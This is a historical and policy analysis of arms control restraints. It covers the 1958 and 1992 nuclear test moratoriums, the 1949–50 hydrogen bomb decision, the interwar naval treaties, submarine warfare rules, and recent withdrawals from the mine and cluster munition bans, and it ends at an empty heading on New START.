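Violations do not always end an agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union broke the missile defense treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and broke the second SALT agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Neither agreement collapsed as a result. The United States negotiated new treaties while these violations were unresolved, and the two governments settled them only in 1989.

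Restraint is more fragile in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying. A peacetime limit can probably survive violations more easily, because a government can protest, investigate and wait without losing a battle.

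Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, asked which agreements between rivals last. He examined 22 legally binding limits on conventional forces in Europe since the end of the First World War, using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany success or failure. He considered four conditions: rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, demilitarized areas, and delegation of tasks to an international organization.

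Attempts tended to fail when great-power rivals limited their total forces, and when they had an agreement but delegated nothing. Lippert suggests that such treaties fix a balance of power while the actual balance keeps changing, as states shift their resources into weapons the treaty doesn't cover or join different alliances. He did not find support for his two hypotheses about which combinations of conditions lead to success. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so 22 cases leave little evidence about each combination. His cases overlap with those of CNAS, so the poor record of limits between great powers in both studies is partly the same evidence counted twice.

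### Whether rivals want different things

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, offers a simpler explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so they share no goal that an agreement could serve. He cites Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain and France, but it has no need to limit their weapons. His main historical case is the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. American officials hoped it would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more offensive missiles, but the largest Soviet buildup came afterwards.

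The Cold War shows that countries with opposed goals can still agree on restraints. Five rows of the CNAS table concern restraints between the United States and the Soviet Union alone, and the study considers all five successful for as long as the Cold War lasted, despite the anti-satellite tests. The two restraints that collapsed did so after the Cold War, in a period that began with better relations.

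Trachtenberg would answer that agreements can exist without making anyone safer. He and CNAS judge the missile defense treaty by different standards. It did restrict missile defenses, which is CNAS's test, but it didn't stop the offensive buildup, which is Trachtenberg's. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues more generally that an agreement's success depends on the purpose one assumes, and that an agreement's purpose can change over time.

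The timing of agreements lends less support to Trachtenberg's argument. Egel and Vaynman find that states have signed agreements both in tense periods (the 1987 missile treaty) and in calm ones (the first SALT agreement of 1972). They give examples rather than totals, and 1987 is not an ideal example of a tense period, since Soviet policy was already changing. Tobias Risse has tested the effect of rivalry statistically, using a new measure of how far states support arms control. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, he argues that rivalry with a major power makes smaller states less supportive, because major powers can shape the terms in their own favor. Rivalry between two major powers increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of an agreement and has no substantial effect on their support.

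The counts therefore contradict the claim that hostile great powers can't agree, but they give some support to the narrower claim that limits on those powers' main weapons tend not to last. They are little help in judging Trachtenberg's view of China today, because the CNAS table includes no limit negotiated between China and the United States alone.

### Restraints never proposed and weapons nobody wanted

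A success rate depends on which cases are counted, and two kinds of case distort it. Governments may never propose a restraint they think is hopeless, so lists of attempts leave it out. If there were three such unproposed restraints for every known attempt, counting them would lower the strict rate from 34 percent to about 9 percent. Bans on weapons that nobody much wanted also raise the rate, because they add easy successes. Four of the 14 plain successes are bans on placing weapons in Antarctica, on the moon, in space or on the seabed, and CNAS says that bans on expanding war into new places succeeded only where deployment had little military value. Without those four, the strict rate is 27 percent. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of the problem by counting technologies instead of agreements, which brings in some technologies that states never limited. But no dataset can include a weapon that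 nobody thought of building, or show how many governments privately considered holding back.

Unilateral and temporary restraints are also easy to miss. In the CNAS table, the row on nuclear tests begins with the 1963 treaty, so it omits the moratorium of 1958–61. The row on the biological weapons ban begins in 1972, three years after Nixon renounced the weapons. Government records are better evidence about such decisions than any rate calculated from counts.

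## The nuclear test moratoriums of 1958 and 1992

Washington and Moscow have twice stopped testing nuclear weapons when no treaty in force required a complete halt. The first pause, which Britain joined, began in November 1958 and lasted 34 months. The second grew out of separate decisions in the early 1990s and still held in mid-November 2026, 34 years after the last American test. Both pauses involved the same activity and much the same rivals, so they offer a closer comparison than most pairs of restraints. American records of the first pause are extensive, but Soviet motives are harder to establish because historians who use those records see the motives mostly as American officials understood them.

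### How the first pause began

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious, the American "Bravo" shot of 1954, yielded 15 megatons, though the testers had expected eight. Its fallout contaminated about 5,000 square miles to dangerous levels and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American warheads, publicly denied that fallout harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. Protest movements grew around the world.

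President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to halt testing partly to protect his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in 1954. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials believed that the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe argued that a ban would leave the United States with important advantages, because it expected the country to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. Both camps appealed to national security, but they disagreed about whether further testing would help the leader or the country trying to catch up.

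At the end of that month the Soviet Union announced it was halting its own tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva over the summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

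On 22 August 1958, the day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did too. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October. Testing stopped after the first week of the talks, during which the Soviet Union held two more tests, according to a later report in TIME magazine.

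### Earthquakes, caverns and inspectors

Other countries can detect the fallout from an atmospheric explosion, but the tremor from an underground one may look like an earthquake. This problem dominated the Geneva talks.

After American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded from the new data that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were more numerous, and harder to tell from explosions, than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, which made a test ban look less practical than it was. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts of their own, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

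A second difficulty, called decoupling, was real. A bomb exploded in a large enough cavern shakes the surrounding rock much less. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, warned that a 100-kiloton test could in theory produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. To be sure of catching such tests, inspectors would have had to visit the site of every Soviet tremor of that size, about 1,715 a year on the mistaken earthquake figures. Cheating this way would have been laborious, since even a ten-kiloton test needed a hole of about a million cubic meters. But the theory survived expert scrutiny, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

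At the end of December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire with the year. The United States would then be free to resume testing, although it would voluntarily hold back while it negotiated. From then on, the American pause was only a statement of intention. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, continued to promise that his country would not be the first to resume.

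France, which had no part in the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The negotiators still came close to a deal that spring. They agreed on a treaty banning all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, with a temporary moratorium on those while scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

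The two sides kept bargaining over how many suspicious sites foreign inspectors could visit in each country each year. Most of these figures come from Burr and Montford, and those for February 1963 come from a later chronology in TIME.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | As few as 12 | A Soviet veto within the control body |
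| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The Americans had arrived at 20 visits a year by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors above the treaty's threshold, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose a state hides five tests among 100 tremors, inspectors choose sites at random, and a visit always exposes a test. Twenty visits would then have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one test, and three visits would have a 14 percent chance. Intelligence about where to look would improve these odds. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought that even a visit to the right place was unlikely to succeed.

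Khrushchev argued that a few inspection visits would be enough to have a "sobering effect" on a would-be cheat. Better seismology could not settle how much risk of exposure would deter a government, because that was a political judgment. The monitoring trade-off also gave him a reason unrelated to testing to keep the number of visits low. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

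### Berlin and the return to testing

Both governments were moving toward new tests by the spring of 1961. The Soviet delegation demanded a control body of three administrators, one of them communist, any of whom could block an inspection. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told President John F. Kennedy that it would be "a matter of luck" whether the United States detected a small secret test. Defense officials and scientists argued in May that the country had to move ahead "because we don't know what others will do".

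That summer a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent need to resume testing, and judged that the United States would keep a technological lead for some time without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly criticized the panel's report. At the end of July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests in 1962 or later. "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon," he told the National Security Council in early August, although he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

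Meanwhile the two countries were in a crisis over West Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights there, and Kennedy was strengthening American forces. On 31 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. The next day it exploded a weapon whose yield American officials estimated at 100 to 150 kilotons. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests that each side would monitor with its own equipment. After a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered American tests without waiting for a reply. He said afterwards that he had no choice because the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

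The first American test, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons, although Kennedy had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet one. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 19,000 times as powerful as that American test. The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over the period from November 1958 to the end of 1962, that is at least 48 a year, compared with about 40 a year before the pause. The comparison is rough, since the earlier figure leaves out underground tests and includes British ones, but it suggests that the moratorium mostly postponed tests.

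### Why the first pause ended

The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, a secret intelligence estimate dated 7 September 1961, gives both military and political motives for the resumption. American analysts thought the most urgent need was probably for missile defense warheads. Soviet forces also wanted lighter bombs, more powerful ones and ones that used less nuclear material. Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. By one Soviet diplomat's count, the Soviet Union was behind, having conducted 70 tests while the United States had conducted nearly 200.

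These needs had been growing for years, so they do little to explain why Khrushchev acted when he did. The analysts considered it very unlikely that the tests could produce usable weapons in the next few months. The Berlin crisis explains the timing better. Since midsummer the Soviet government had displayed military aircraft, suspended troop cuts and raised its defense budget, and the West had not given way. The analysts believed that Khrushchev then turned to testing as a more forceful demonstration, probably deciding in late July. They thought he announced the decision just before a conference of neutral states in Belgrade because he expected the conference to condemn any resumption.

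Khrushchev offered a similar explanation. According to TIME, he told two visiting British politicians that he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany. Leaders often explain their decisions for effect, but his account agrees with his opponents' secret assessment. TIME guessed that he had turned against a treaty at least six months earlier. That could also be right, since the analysts noticed that Soviet interest in the negotiations had disappeared by early spring. He may have given up on a treaty first and decided later when to resume testing.

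The Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months, which shortened the time between the decision to resume testing and the first explosion to perhaps five weeks. These preparations do not show that Soviet leaders had already decided to test. The analysts believed that in the spring those leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. If they were right, the Soviet Union was preparing partly because it expected American tests, and the United States was in fact moving toward resuming them. The analysts did not rule out secret Soviet tests during the pause, but they cited no evidence of any.

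The failure to agree on inspections is the weakest explanation for the end of the 1958 moratorium. The pause had lasted nearly three years without inspections, and the Soviet Union ended it openly, with a day's notice. Inspections can reveal secret tests but can't stop a government willing to test in public. Agreement on inspections might still have helped, because it would have produced a treaty, which Khrushchev would probably have found more embarrassing to abandon than a voluntary pause.

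Moore (2026), in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that the British government was very reluctant to see testing resume and that neither the military nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Ministers found it convenient to cite technical necessity, but their real need was to support the United States, where the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories lobbied hard. Moore's evidence doesn't show why Khrushchev resumed testing, but it does show that a government can return to testing with little demand from its own military or scientists, and that claims of technical need may hide a political motive.

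Military demand for tests probably made it likely that both sides would eventually resume testing. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a reason to resume first, in the summer of 1961. By then, neither side was under a binding commitment not to test.

### What the 1963 treaty banned

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In interviews collected by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, the American diplomats James Goodby and Thomas Pickering recall drafting most of its text in the summer of 1962. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice between this draft and a ban on all tests, verified by inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both, but eleven months later it accepted the limited treaty with very minor changes.

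In between, the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both leaders, Khrushchev's quarrel with China had deepened, and one more attempt at a complete ban had failed. Khrushchev had accepted inspections in principle but would not allow more than three a year, while Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiators to settle for five. Goodby doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three. He hoped that very thorough inspections might make up for their small number, but the Soviet side refused to discuss what inspectors would be allowed to do. The gap had narrowed to two inspections a year, though other disagreements would probably have remained even if it had closed.

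Underground testing continued partly because excluding it from the treaty avoided this dispute. Each side could monitor the atmosphere, space and the oceans from outside the other's territory. Allowing underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to people who wanted new weapons. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had advised Kennedy that under a limited ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty once the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate ratified it by 80 votes to 19.

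The treaty therefore stopped the tests that most alarmed the public but did little to limit weapons development. Burr and Montford conclude that it even helped the superpowers' arms programs by making underground tests routine. Still, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric testing. France and China refused to sign, and then held about 50 and 23 atmospheric tests respectively.

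### The second pause

The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990 on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report, says it involved eight charges and a yield of 70 kilotons. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium the next year. The United States last tested in September 1992, just before an act of Congress suspended testing for nine months. The act permitted a few more tests before October 1996, mainly for safety and reliability, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the suspension and never used the permitted tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the legal ban, but the United States did not resume testing.

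France and China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, the year the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted the recent tests.

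The major powers could stop testing because they had other ways to maintain their weapons. In the 1990s the United States set up a program called stockpile stewardship. Engineers take sample warheads apart and replace aging components, while physicists simulate explosions on supercomputers, using data from more than 1,000 earlier American tests. They check the simulations with powerful lasers and with subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The pause ended one method of maintaining and improving the arsenal, so the armed forces lost less than they would have by giving up the weapons.

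A testing moratorium may also protect the American lead. Experts told Defense News that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, 2025). Bethe's panel made much the same argument in 1958. The argument was available during both pauses, so it can't have been enough by itself to preserve the first.

Advocates of testing point to the limits of simulation. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, reports that Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, wants tests to learn how modern electronics would survive a nuclear blast. He says the existing models date from when transistors were thousands of times larger. His concern is how nuclear weapons affect other equipment, not whether the warheads work.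 His example is a Chinese nuclear explosion in space, and an American test that reproduced one would also violate the 1963 treaty.

### Monitoring under an unratified treaty

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States.

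The treaty has still changed how states watch each other. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing for its entry into force, described the monitoring system in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a 2026 interview with Chernenko in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The system will have 337 stations and laboratories and is more than 90 percent complete. It monitors tremors and low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans, and it samples the air for radioactive material. Its designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons, and it now detects explosions of 500 tons anywhere on Earth, a tenth of the five kilotons at which the 1958 scientists hoped to catch most underground tests. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities. It finished the last one a month after it revoked its ratification, and it still sends data.

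Floyd argues that the 188 states that have signed the treaty are already committed to its aims. But on-site inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, though about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia in November 2026. The major powers have therefore kept up the second pause, like the first, without treaty inspections of test sites, but with far better monitoring instruments.

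### Accusations of very small tests

Current disputes concern explosions below the 500-ton threshold. Floyd expects the system to become more sensitive but says it will never register yields near zero. The nuclear powers understand the treaty to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Such an experiment can look much like a permitted subcritical one from the outside.

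In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy tests them constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by his vice president and defense secretary didn't settle the matter. Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Among other charges, the United States alleges that China carried out a test in 2020.

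These accusations have revived the question of decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. It said the purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the muffled tests that China allegedly conducts. American officials worried about the same technique in 1959, although they then feared it could hide far larger explosions.

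Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, discussed a possible remedy in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another use radiation detectors to monitor their subcritical experiments, so that observers could confirm that no chain reaction had occurred. This would not require the treaty to enter into force, but it would bring foreign observers into some of the most secret places in each country.

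A year after Trump's order, no major power had openly resumed testing, and the accusations of secret tests remained unproven. Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no steps that year toward explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In mid-November, Floyd described the global moratorium as still in place. Digi24 reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, told Kommersant that month that Russia would take "proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or any other country tested. Ulyanov thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

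### What the two pauses can isolate

The 1958 moratorium broke down within three years, while the 1992 moratorium has lasted for more than three decades. Neither had a comprehensive treaty in force or inspectors at the test sites, so those absences can't explain the difference. Rivalry alone can't explain it either, because the second moratorium began when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good but has continued through Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START.

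It is harder to tell which of the remaining differences mattered, because they all favor restraint and developed over the same years. By the time rivalry returned, the major powers had reliable warheads, ways to maintain them without explosions, a sensitive monitoring network, and a treaty that most of the world had signed. But the United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty existed and before its simulation program was well developed, so neither can have caused the halt, although both may have helped sustain it.

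India, Pakistan and North Korea, the countries that tested after 1996, faced the same monitoring and international disapproval as everyone else, but they had little test data and much to learn. Similarly, the Soviet Union, which was the first to resume testing in 1961, had conducted fewer tests than the United States. This pattern also suggests that the military value of testing strongly affects whether countries test. The evidence is not conclusive, because India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed the test ban treaty, and each had regional enemies or other reasons to display its weapons.

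The second pause also had decades to become established before serious rivalry returned. The two cases can't show whether a pause that began during intense rivalry would last if monitoring were good but the rivals still had much to gain from testing.

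## Other restraints that broke under security pressure

Nine years before the first test moratorium, the American government considered not building the hydrogen bomb. It rejected that restraint within four months, before anyone had proposed it to the Soviet Union.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with a program to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb, if necessary on the same scale as the program that had produced the first atomic bombs. The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

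In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and able to devastate hundreds of square miles. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority program to build it. In the same report, they asked the Atomic Energy Commission to study making more fissile material and to speed up work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they weren't against nuclear weapons in general.

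The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test. The whole committee believed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, so a country that did not test the weapon could not have relied on it.

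The commissioners split three to two against development. The memorandum that their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman in November 1949, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, lists the points on which all five agreed. They thought the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States, and that by 1956 the program might add little to the area American forces could destroy. They also agreed that a bomb too large for an aircraft could arrive by ship, which might leave the United States more vulnerable than its rival. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, nevertheless objected that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

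On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that sole Soviet possession of the weapon "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They thought these points outweighed any moral objection.

Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. They brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In his letter to Lilienthal that day, archived as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), Truman ordered only a study of whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace that the commission and the Defense Department would set together. In March he secretly ordered an all-out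 effort.

### The offer that nobody made

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found that neither government raised an alternative with the other, although several of the Americans involved wanted to. Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners who favored the bomb, recommended approaching Moscow through secret channels first and going ahead if that failed or could not be done soon. Henry Smyth, who opposed the bomb, wanted to announce a decision against it and offer new negotiations at the same time.

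Bundy's claim that no one presented such choices to the president is not strictly true, because Lilienthal's memorandum described both the Dean–Strauss plan and the conditional pledge, and Truman passed it to Acheson on 14 November. But nobody turned either idea into a proposal Truman could adopt. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and the staff working for Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal never studied a ban on thermonuclear tests.

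The chances after January 1950 were poorer. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The American plan at the time required an international authority with inspectors, which the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected. A day later Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested telling the United Nations that the United States would suspend the project once Moscow accepted adequate controls. When asked about this at a press conference, the president had no comment on the suggestion and said he was constantly urging international control (Truman Library, 1950). In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, pressed Acheson to seek an agreement before the first test. Acheson would not change the plan. The United States tested a thermonuclear device that November,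 and the Soviet Union exploded one less than a year later.

The simplest explanation is that American leaders did not trust Stalin. The Berlin blockade was recent, and the communists had just won in China. Bundy ranks this mistrust above the other causes, but he thinks how Truman reached the decision also mattered. Secrecy kept the debate to a handful of people. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. When journalists began to write about the issue in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public argument could start. Oppenheimer, disgusted by the lobbying for the bomb, may have moved to flat opposition that was easy to dismiss. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reports that he conceded at his 1954 security hearing that the majority's statement had opposed the program itself and not only a crash effort, though he denied that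 the opposition was meant to be permanent.

Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave him a solid reason. This was a good objection to renouncing the bomb unilaterally but not to a conditional pledge, which would have released the United States if the Soviet Union refused or tested.

Asking the Soviet Union for a pledge would also have carried little risk, if the physicist Herbert York was right. He compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, because its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it meanwhile. The American test of 1952 may even have helped Soviet designers, since its fallout held clues to a better design. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but doubts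 that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet lead. York also had evidence that nobody had in 1949, when the commissioners believed that keeping pace required immediate, vigorous action. Stalin might well have refused a pledge, as there is no sign that his government hesitated over the bomb. But nobody asked, so the case is evidence only that American officials expected a refusal.

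### Naval limits between the wars

The naval limits of the 1920s took effect and lasted about 14 years. The Washington treaty of 1922 set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years. The United States and Japan gave up large building programs already under way. Japan accepted its lower ratio in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

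Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but did not limit in number, so the powers built them right up to the permitted size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of this gap for the three largest navies. Coe and Vaynman credit the two treaties with suppressing naval competition until the mid-1930s. They quote the British Admiralty's view that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would readily detect a large one, so secret cheating was a tolerable risk.

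Japan left the naval treaties openly. Many of its naval officers believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to defeat a fleet crossing the Pacific, but the 1922 Washington treaty gave them 60 percent. The government signed the 1930 London treaty over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi that November. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It then demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, walked out of a new conference in January 1936 when they refused, and was free of the limits at the end of that year.

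The 70 percent argument can't explain the timing, because Japanese officers had made it in 1921 too. Tomosaburo Kato, then navy minister, accepted 60 percent because he believed Japan would lose an unrestricted building race with the United States. By 1934 men who thought as he did had lost control of naval policy, which makes domestic politics a better explanation than a new military need. But the two are hard to separate entirely, because Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 had made war with the United States more likely and warships more valuable. Kato was right about the race. In 1940 Congress authorized an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent, far more than Japan could match.

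### The submarine rules

The 1930 London treaty also set rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships. These rules had no expiry date, and in 1936 the powers restated them in a separate protocol that other countries could join. Germany joined that year. The rules kept the older duty to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, unless it refused to stop or resisted. A submarine therefore still had to expose itself on the surface.

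Germany began the Second World War by ordering its submarines to follow the rules, although one of them sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of war with Britain. Germany then loosened the orders in stages, and in August 1940 it declared that it would sink ships without warning in a wide area around Britain. The British had meanwhile armed their merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which put surfaced submarines in even more danger.

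The United States protested against unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 and gave it as a reason for entering the First World War. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

Retaliation explains the gradual German and British escalation fairly well, but it explains the American order less well, because Japan had attacked a fleet and its submarines had not yet waged a campaign against merchant shipping. American naval planners had discussed unrestricted warfare before Pearl Harbor because Japan was an island country that depended on imported oil, food and metals. The attack seems to have removed the political obstacle to a policy the navy already found attractive. After the war,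 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but it did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and Americans had fought in the same way.

### Mines and cluster munitions

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets a member leave on six months' notice. Five members bordering Russia gave notice in 2025. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, which the other four had never joined.

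The Polish and Baltic defense ministers said in a joint statement in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland, whose border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometers long, gave similar reasons. Russia had never joined either treaty, so the five countries had accepted a one-sided restraint from the start. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that restraint seem more dangerous, and armies saw again how effective mines can be when Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

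The International Committee of the Red Cross and anti-mine campaigners replied that most victims are civilians, often killed or injured years after the fighting, and that mines have limited military value in modern war. They also argued that a humanitarian rule is of little use if states keep it only while they feel safe. The war in Ukraine does not easily settle the dispute over military value, because both sides combined mines with drones and artillery. Some critics suspected that the withdrawals were mainly a signal of resolve. That is plausible for Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention, since Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it decided to leave. But a government that wanted to buy them would also have to leave first.

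Norway is the most useful comparison because it belongs to NATO and borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban, as did about 160 other states. Its decision shows that fear of Russia did not make withdrawal automatic. It doesn't prove that the countries that withdrew had no military need to do so, because Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's and lies in the far north.

Ukraine had a different legal problem because, under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The drafters meant the withdrawal clause to keep the ban in force when armies were most tempted to break it, but the clause also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while still at peace.

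### The expiry of New START

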